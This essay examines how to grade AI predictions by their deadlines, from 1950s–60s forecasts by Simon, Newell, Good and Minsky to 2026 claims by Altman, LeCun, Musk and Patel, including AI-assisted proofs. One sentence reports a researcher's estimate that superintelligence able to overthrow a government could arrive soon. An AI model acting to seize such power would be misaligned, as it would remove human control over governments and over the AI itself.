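Minsky's prediction that few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm comes closest to being fulfilled. If machines beat most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks, a grader can fairly judge it fulfilled in about 2026. But a grader who thinks poorly defined work, such as running a company for ten years, makes up a large part of intellect will leave it open.

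Good's machine has to meet a much higher standard, because it must surpass the cleverest person, not just most people, at every intellectual activity. Simon's "any work" includes nursing and roofing, which no machine can take over in 2026. Neither event has happened. Machines do not rule the world either, although many people now spend their working lives tending them, which Butler might have cited as support for his prediction.

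### When a computer proved an important new theorem

The theorem prediction's fulfilment date is the hardest of the six to determine. Computers contributed to proofs long before they could find important ones, so the date depends on how a grader defines "discover", "important" and "new".

Simon and Newell's 1957 prediction was false when its deadline passed in November 1967. They had some reason for confidence when they made it. The year before, their Logic Theory Machine had found proofs in elementary logic by trying chains of possible axioms. According to Wolfram Science's *Automated theorem proving*, it succeeded with a few simple theorems, but its searches soon became far too slow. Those theorems were also already known. The closest success within the ten years came in the mid-1960s, when researchers working at a terminal with a program called SAM V proved a new lemma in lattice theory,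 but the lemma was a minor result and people had guided the search.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The theorem was new and important, but Appel and Haken had worked out how to reduce the problem to a long list of cases, and they used the computer to check them. The 1989 newsgroup post *Computers in mathematical proofs*, by henry, describes a later proof that relied even more heavily on a computer. Clement Lam used 3,000 hours on a Cray supercomputer, spread over two years, to rule out a certain kind of finite geometry. Nobody could check Lam's proof by hand, although a person could in principle have checked the four-colour proof that way. In both cases, however, people had designed the search and knew what they were looking for.

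In 1996, William McCune's program EQP became the first to settle a well-known conjecture largely by itself. It proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. McCune supplied the statement and the program's settings, and the program found the proof. Whether the result is important enough to fulfill the theorem prediction is a matter of taste. A grader who accepts it will date that prediction's fulfillment to within a year of the chess prediction's.

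More recent systems can also find results that nobody had stated beforehand. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in the spring of 2025. It improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36, and fell short in eight. Gómez-Serrano thought a specialist could have found any one of the improvements in a few months.

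The results of autumn 2026 were clearly important. In September an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. It was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved (Scientific American, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, singled out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

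On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It limits how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a smooth estimate. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code compiles, that it proves the right statement, and that several independent checkers accept it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors. The proof appeared 69 years and six days after Simon's lecture.

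Three days later Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that computer scientists already had an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, but it relied on random choices. The best algorithm without random choices took time proportional to *n* α(*n*), where *n* is the size of the network and α is a function that grows so slowly that it never exceeds 4 for any network people could build. The new algorithm removes the α(*n*) factor, which researchers had failed to do for decades. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra had "entirely generated" the main ideas. They verified the result,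 then simplified and clarified it.

If the computer has to make the discovery, the spanning-tree result fits Simon and Newell's wording better than the Riemann proof does. In *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Yates (2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge wrote that he had found his proof "working with Claude". Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a news report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. A grader who wants as little human help as possible can therefore use October as the date.

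A stricter grader might want the machine to come up with the statement as well as the proof. Two proofs from 23 November partly meet that standard. Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s. Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute an *n* × *n* matrix's permanent, a relative of the determinant, grows faster than any polynomial in *n*. He didn't specify how much faster. Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of exp(Ω(log^(4/3) *n*)) and OpenAI's gives exp(Ω(log^(5/4) *n*)), so each proves a more precise statement than the one people had asked the machines to prove.

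Simon and Newell did not require humans to understand the proof, so the fulfilment date doesn't depend on when they do. Some mathematicians won't be satisfied until they understand the arguments. Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects people to need years to work out the ideas for themselves. A grader who still requires human understanding can use a weaker form of the hypothesis, which AI had proved by October. Human experts have worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

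| What the grader requires | A result that qualifies | Year | Delay after 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An important new theorem, with a computer checking the cases | four-colour theorem | 1976 | 9 years |
| A computer finds the whole proof of an open conjecture | Robbins conjecture | 1996 | 29 years |
| A computer finds results nobody had stated, however small | AlphaEvolve's improvements | 2025 | 58 years |
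| A computer supplies the main ideas for a major result | Unique Games Conjecture, minimum spanning trees | 2026 | 59 years |
| A computer helps to solve the most famous problem of all | Riemann hypothesis | 2026 | 59 years |

The delay ranges from 90 to 590 percent of the original ten-year horizon, but in every row the prediction is false with its deadline and correct without it. A grader can therefore settle it without deciding which of these results Simon and Newell would have accepted.

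### The verdicts under four rules

The table below gives each prediction's verdict as of December 2026. Under the exclusion rule, the grader drops the two undated claims and holds the other four to the speakers' own deadlines. Under the no-deadline rule, the grader ignores all deadlines, including those the speakers stated.

| Prediction | Stated | Event happened | Short deadline | Long deadline | No deadline | Exclusion |
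|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler: machine supremacy | 1863 | not yet | false (1963) | open (2863) | open | excluded |
| Simon and Newell: chess | 1957 | 1997 | false (1967) | false (1968) | correct | false |
| Simon and Newell: theorem | 1957 | 1976 to 2026 | false (1967) | false (1968) | correct | false |
| Simon: any work | 1965 | not yet | false (1980) | false (1985) | open | false |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | 1965 | not yet | false (1999) | false (2000) | open | false |
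| Minsky: AI substantially solved | 1967 | about 2026, disputed | false (1992) | false (1999) | correct | excluded |
| **Hit rate** | | | **0 of 6 (0%)** | **0 of 5 (0%)** | **3 of 3 (100%)** | **0 of 4 (0%)** |

The hit rate is zero under three of the rules and 100 percent under the fourth, because the fourth leaves open predictions out of the count. If the three open predictions are included, the rate is 3 of 6, or 50 percent. If the grader also leaves Minsky's prediction open, the rate falls to 2 of 6, or 33 percent.

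Only the verdict on Butler's prediction changes between the short and the long deadline, and the evidence for both deadlines is very weak. Minsky's prediction fails for any plausible length of a generation. Even a generous 40 years would have run out in 2007, and the prediction becomes correct only if "a generation" can mean 59 years. Weighting each possible deadline by its plausibility doesn't change the verdict, because every plausible deadline passed long ago.

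The chess and theorem predictions change from false to correct if the grader drops the ten-year deadline. This can happen by accident, because someone who remembers that Simon and Newell predicted a computer chess champion, but forgets when they expected it, will remember them as having been right. Dropping the deadlines from Simon's later prediction and Good's changes both from false to open, which replaces a final verdict with no verdict and discards information the speakers provided.

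The mathematician Richard Bellman attacked Simon and Newell's predictions in *Operations Research* soon after they appeared. In *Letter to the Editor---Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarise his view of the predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and answer each charge. If Bellman meant that the events would not happen within ten years, he was right about both chess and the theorem. A grader who removes the deadline to be generous to Simon and Newell would have to mark him wrong on both.

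### Were early AI researchers wildly optimistic?

The five predictions from 1957 to 1967 support the common view that the first AI researchers were wildly optimistic about timing, though some support it more than others. Simon and Newell expected a computer chess champion within ten years, and it took nearly 40. Simon expected machines to be able to do any work within 20 years, and 61 years later they still can't. If Minsky's prediction came true in 2026, it took about twice as long as he allowed, which is a large error but hardly a wild one for a forecast of that length.

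Simon and Newell look much better when judged on what machines would eventually be able to do. In 1957 a computer that proved important theorems was a strange idea, and anyone who said it would never happen was more wrong than they were. A fair description of their record has to separate the direction, which they got right, from the dates, which were much too early.

Their optimism may also have been reasonable given what they knew. Armstrong and colleagues judged that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, was wildly inaccurate but would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised the field from outside, was much nearer the truth, although by ordinary standards the insiders should have been the better judges.

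Six well-known predictions are not a representative sample of what early researchers thought. Simon contributed to three of them, so his temperament alone could explain half of the set. Butler was not a researcher, and he feared what he predicted. Short-term predictions are also more likely to become famous, because they have had time to fail. A 1965 prediction that human-level AI was 200 years away would not appear on a list of famous mistakes, because it isn't due until 2165.

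In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) reached a more moderate view after reading several histories of the field and tracking down many of the original predictions. He found that excitement about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how much excitement the best-known predictions imply. After about 1973, few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs with a narrow commercial use.

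Recent forecasters have also made the opposite mistake. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that forecasters still expected the proof in 2035 a week before it came. The night before the announcement, somebody at a dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. A commenter on his blog had bet a penny that somebody would settle the hypothesis by the end of 2027, and won.

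### Earlier and later predictions compared

The MIRI dataset is a larger collection and gives better evidence of whether early forecasters were unusual. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares the dataset's early and late entries by their minPY dates. All six predictions from before 1980 had horizons shorter than the median, so those forecasters look more optimistic than their successors.

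A survey from the same period suggests that their colleagues were less hopeful. The British AI researcher Donald Michie published it in 1973, after polling 63 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. Almost all of them expected human-level machines to take more than 20 years, and the median answer was 50. AI Impacts compared the survey with ten others from 2005 or later, which commonly had medians of 20 to 40 years. Michie's median was the third longest of the eleven.

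The figure of 50 years is imprecise because Michie's respondents apparently had no options between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected a wait of 35 years would have had to choose one or the other. Still, 63 answers are better evidence of what researchers believed than six statements, and they don't fit the claim that the whole field expected success within a generation. Fifty years from 1973 is 2023, which is much closer to the results of 2026 than Simon's deadline of 1985 is.

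People predicted similar waits for AI before and after 2000. For any length of wait, the shares of the two groups who expected AI within that time differ by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Over the whole dataset, the correlation between the year of a prediction and the length of the predicted wait is only 0.13. AI Impacts warns that this figure is weak evidence about long-term trends because most of the predictions come from the last decade or two of the dataset.

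Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions probably had the same flaws as the failed ones, because the failed predictions placed AI about as far in the future as the whole collection did. AI Impacts objects that failed predictions are unrepresentative even of their own time, because predictions with short timelines fail first.

Suppose three people predicted in 1980 when AI would arrive, three more did so in 1990 and three more in 2000, and each time one said 10 years, one said 20 and one said 30. By 2011, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three of the ten-year ones, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions make up a third of the total but half of the failures, even though people's habits never changed. If habits had stayed the same in the real data too, the failed predictions should have had noticeably shorter waits than the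 rest. Instead, their waits were similar to those in the whole collection, which suggests that later forecasters predicted fewer long waits than earlier ones.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the direct comparison, in which the groups from before and after 2000 were much alike. AI Impacts gives more weight to the direct comparison. In its view, if the earlier forecasts were made with bad methods, the similarity counts against current forecasts, because decades of new information should have changed the answers.

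It adds that forecasters may give similar answers without having ignored the evidence. Someone who gives human-level AI a 2.3 percent chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already arrived, will put the median about 30 years away. If 30 years pass and nothing else changes, the same reasoning gives 30 years again. The first forecast would look like a failure under a deadline set at the median, although the forecaster had given human-level AI only an even chance of arriving by then.

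## Verdicts on undated AI statements since 2022

Most predictions made about AI since 2022 have no known outcome yet, so a grader can still set their deadlines without hindsight. Anyone grading Simon and Newell's chess prediction today already knows when a computer beat the world champion. Some statements made since 2022 ruled out something that a later model did, so their outcomes are also known.

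### "A few thousand days"

On 23 September 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a short blog essay, *The Intelligence Age*, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)" (Altman, 2024). He added that it might take longer, but said he was confident of getting there. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses human ability, a higher bar than human-level AI.

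Journalists began converting the phrase at once. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, a report for Fortune, kept Altman's words. OODA Loop, a technology news site, told its readers that superintelligence could emerge "within the next decade". That is one reading among several:

| "A few thousand days" read as | Length | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
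| 2,000 days | 5½ years | 16 March 2030 |
| 3,000 days | 8 years 2½ months | 10 December 2032 |
| a decade | 3,652 days | 23 September 2034 |
| 5,000 days | 13 years 8 months | 2 June 2038 |

"A few thousand" can't mean less than two thousand, and most people use "a few" for three or more, so 3,000 days is the best single reading. The exclamation mark suggests that Altman thought the wait was strikingly short, which counts against 5,000. A grader could first call the timing late on 17 March 2030 under the strictest reading of 2,000 days, or on 11 December 2032 under the most natural reading of 3,000. Only 803 days had passed by 5 December 2026.

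Even in 2038, a literal-minded grader couldn't mark Altman's statement false, because he said only that the short wait was possible. Luu left out Kaku's "may" sentences for the same reason. Altman's confidence that "we'll get there" has no time limit. The deadlines in the table are therefore only for judging whether superintelligence arrived in the time he mentioned. A verdict should include the words "it is possible" beside the date, or readers will think he made a promise.

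The event could also come early. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50 percent, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at about 20 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down.

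If superintelligence arrived in 2028, Altman would be correct by any deadline in the table but wrong under the rule Mullins used. Her window of 30 percent on either side of 3,000 days runs from June 2030 to May 2035, so 2028 would be too early. "In a few thousand days" can mean either around that time or by that time, and a grader has to decide now which reading to use. "By that time" fits better, since Altman was telling readers that the wait might be short.

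Altman also predicted in 2025 that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends on 20 January 2029. Jessica Taylor files this prediction under 2029 in her yearly collection, jessicata. It has a lower bar than the essay's prediction, so it doesn't clarify the essay's deadline, and the essay's prediction wouldn't be late if AGI missed the 2029 date.

### The object on the table

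In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Yann LeCun*) that a machine can't become intelligent from text alone, because text holds so little of what people know about the world. His example was that an object on a table obviously moves with the table when somebody pushes it. LeCun believed that no text in the world explained this, and concluded that even a "GPT 5000" trained on text was "never gonna learn about this".

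LeCun gave no date, but his claim could be judged without one. ChatGPT, which ran on a model trained on text, came out that November and could already answer questions of this kind, so his denial proved false after about ten months. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, but it is weaker evidence against LeCun because it could also take in images.

LeCun could fairly object to a test that uses his exact example, because later models may have trained on the online interview, which explains what happens to the object. A tester should therefore change the details, for instance by putting a lamp on a trolley.

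Scott Alexander took that precaution too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had collected everyday problems that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, got wrong, such as keeping count of trophies on a table. He took the failures as evidence that a system needs more than a large amount of language to learn from. In *My Bet*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes putting Marcus's questions word for word to an advanced version of GPT-3. He paired each with a similar question of his own, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. The newer model solved problems that GPT-2 had failed, and the extra questions showed no sign of cheating.

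In 2023, Taylor's test for AI models was a prompt asking for a sequence of 20 words with a set number of doubled and tripled words. Taylor wouldn't have been surprised to see that exact prompt solved by 2025, but expected that models would still fail at "something nearby that's easy for humans". Taylor now marks that expectation false and blames underestimating progress, especially in models trained to reason. In January 2026, a reader added that two current models had solved the original prompt on the first attempt.

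Denials like these can fail quickly because critics who want to show what language models lack look for a task, preferably a simple one, that the current model gets wrong. Such a task is often only slightly too hard for that model, a new model comes out within months, and anyone can test it by typing in the question. A prediction that no machine will ever replace a plumber takes much longer to test.

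Models have also learned to do harder tasks in mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. A 2023 claim that language models would never do serious mathematics was therefore disproved within three years.

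A prediction that something will "never" happen can only be proved wrong, so sceptics do better when they set a date. In 2025 Marcus predicted that, by the end of that year, no single system would solve more than four tasks from a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. One of the tasks was writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. jessicata grades the prediction correct. One reader replied that a model from late 2025 could probably write the code as well.

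### Denials that still stand

LeCun's wider claim has lasted longer than his example. In the same interview he said, "I don't think we can train a machine to be intelligent purely from text". "Intelligent" is too vague to grade, but he later made the claim more specific. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* (Economist Writing Every Day) quotes him as saying that "just training on text" is never going to produce human-level intelligence.

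LeCun supported this with arithmetic. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly one megabyte a second. That comes to 58 trillion bytes, which he rounds up to 10¹⁴. He estimates that a person would need 400,000 years to read a language model's training text, but a four-year-old has already taken in as much data by eye.

Nobody has refuted LeCun's claim that AI cannot reach human level by learning from text alone, and it may stay open even if human-level AI arrives soon. Developers now train their leading models on images as well as text, and also by rewarding them for success at practice tasks. If one of these models reached human level tomorrow, LeCun could reply that it had not learned from text alone. Somebody would have to build a human-level machine from text alone to refute him, and no company has much reason to try, so a condition about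 the method can make a denial as hard to refute as a missing date does.

The theory behind the claim is easier to test. If text contains too little about the physical world, text-trained models should fail at simple physics, and LeCun's own example of such a failure was the object on the table. The models' success on that example removes some support for the wider claim but doesn't refute it. A grader can record the example as false and the wider claim as open, with a note that the wider claim has held for almost five years.

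LeCun has also said that "autoregressive" language models, which write one word after another, are not the way to superhuman intelligence. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* reproduces the exchange, in which Fridman puts to him both the claim that these models are "not the way we're going to make progress" towards superhuman intelligence and the claim that they won't go "all the way". The first claim is hard to defend after the proofs of autumn 2026, at least for mathematics, but the second is still open. A grader who treats them as one prediction could report LeCun as refuted or unrefuted to suit the argument.

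Some statements sound like denials but make no prediction. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote that there is "currently very little evidence" that AI systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Ord was describing the present, so his statement would not become false if a model discovered a new field in 2027, and a grader should leave it out.

### Setting deadlines for two November predictions

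On 10 November 2026 Elon Musk wrote that Grok 4.8, which his company xAI had not yet released, would fall short of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In the same post, he predicted that the next major version, Grok 5, would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an essay on mathematics and AI research. Patel thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is "only a couple of years away", and possibly a couple of months. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

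These are short, slightly imprecise horizons, and a grader can fix them while both outcomes are unknown:

| Prediction | Earliest deadline | Latest deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: Grok 5 passes Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 January 2027 | 10 February 2027 |
| Patel: AI matches the best human AI researchers | 13 November 2028 | 13 November 2029 |
| Patel: AI matches the best experts in every field | 31 December 2029 | 31 December 2030 |

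Musk gave two possible deadlines, two months and three months. If Grok 5 gets ahead in late January, he will have missed the first but met the second. Taylor faced the same choice with a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be writing 90 percent of code "in 3 to 6 months". As with other ranges, Taylor used the later deadline, September 2025, and still marked the prediction false.

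"A couple of years" usually means two, but people use it loosely, so the latest deadline allows three. Patel's essay rules out a much later deadline, because it says AI will match experts in every field only after AI research is automated. The automation of AI research therefore can't be due later than the matching of experts, which has a date. The essay mentions a "couple of months" only as a possibility, so that phrase sets no deadline. The two dates for "by 2030" differ only in whether 2030 itself counts.

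The predicted events need precise definitions too. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026), both models scored 59 in August on an index of how well AI uses tools and carries out tasks with many steps. A month later, Musk rated Grok 4.7 as roughly level with Claude Opus 5, so xAI had caught up one version earlier by the index than by Musk's judgement. In February, someone who favours Grok 5 could probably find an index that puts it ahead. It is better to name the index now and to decide that a tie doesn't count as being ahead.

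No index measures whether AI matches the best AI researchers. Anthropic reported that by August its model Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. But even 100 percent wouldn't show that Claude did the work as well as the best person could. The "human judge" method suits this question better. Kokotajlo and Erdil, for instance, disagree about how soon AI will match the best researchers, so if both said in November 2028 that it had, few people would dispute the verdict.

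Checking the original post also helps. jessicata at first treated a claim by the forecaster Testingthewaters as already due, much as the collection had misdated Forethought's claim to 2035. Testingthewaters pointed out that the original post gave a deadline of 1 February 2026, which had not yet passed.

### When a speaker predicts the same thing again

Deadlines are harder to apply to people who repeat a prediction. If a speaker says "soon" every year, a grader can count one claim from the first date, count only the latest statement, or count every statement separately. Suppose somebody says every year from 2007 to 2026 that a technology is coming soon, the grader allows five years for "soon", and the technology arrives in 2027. The speaker is wrong if the grader counts from the first date, because the deadline was 2012, but right if only the latest statement counts. If every statement counts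 separately, the five from 2022 onwards are correct and the other fifteen are false, a hit rate of 25 percent.

If a speaker makes the same prediction once a year for *n* years and the event happens the year after the last statement, a grader who allows each statement *h* years (no more than *n*) will count *h* of the *n* statements as correct. The hit rate, *h*/*n*, depends only on when the speaker started making the prediction and how much time the grader allows.

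In 2024 Musk said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which set a deadline at the end of 2025. jessicata grades this "mostly false" and notes that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to judge. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". This second prediction has a deadline of 31 December 2026, which was 26 days away on 5 December.

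| What the grader counts | Verdict on 5 December 2026 | If it arrives by 31 December | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first statement only | false | false | false |
| Each statement | one false, one open | one false, one correct | two false |
| The latest statement only | open | correct | false |

The wording changed a little between the two years, but both statements describe AI that beats every human, so it is reasonable to treat them as one prediction made twice. IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, covers Musk's next remark on the subject. On 14 September 2026, a user asked him how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, and he answered that AGI would be Grok 5. This remark belongs in a separate entry because AGI is usually a lower bar than superintelligence and he gave no date. A grader who mistook it for the latest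 version of the old prediction would have no deadline to apply, and would give no verdict at the end of 2026.

The main weakness of counting only the latest statement is that a speaker who renews the prediction before each deadline can never be judged wrong. The rule is fair for showing what somebody believes now. Forecasters should revise when they learn something new, and weather forecasters aren't graded only on what they said a week ahead. But a revision doesn't cancel the earlier forecast for people who had already acted on it.

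Counting every statement has the opposite fault, because it gives the most weight to whoever speaks most often. Patel repeated the 2030 date on 24 November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), an episode answering critics of the essay. The event and the deadline were the same, so a second entry would count one opinion twice. To avoid this, AI Impacts dropped repeats made less than ten years apart, and Sotala used each person's earliest prediction.

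Using the earliest statement works well for speakers who keep postponing a date, as Musk did, but badly for those who move it closer. Earlier in 2026, Patel would probably have said superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. If it arrives in 2034, that older view will look about right and Patel's later prediction of 2030 will be false. A grader who kept only the older view would miss the error, even though the later prediction was bolder and was the one Patel published.

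A workable rule is to open a new entry only when the speaker changes the deadline or the event, and to link it to the old entry, which keeps its own verdict. Musk's record would then read "superhuman AI: due end of 2025, false; postponed once, to end of 2026, open". If he postpones the deadline again in January, the new date would be added to the record and both earlier ones would stay.
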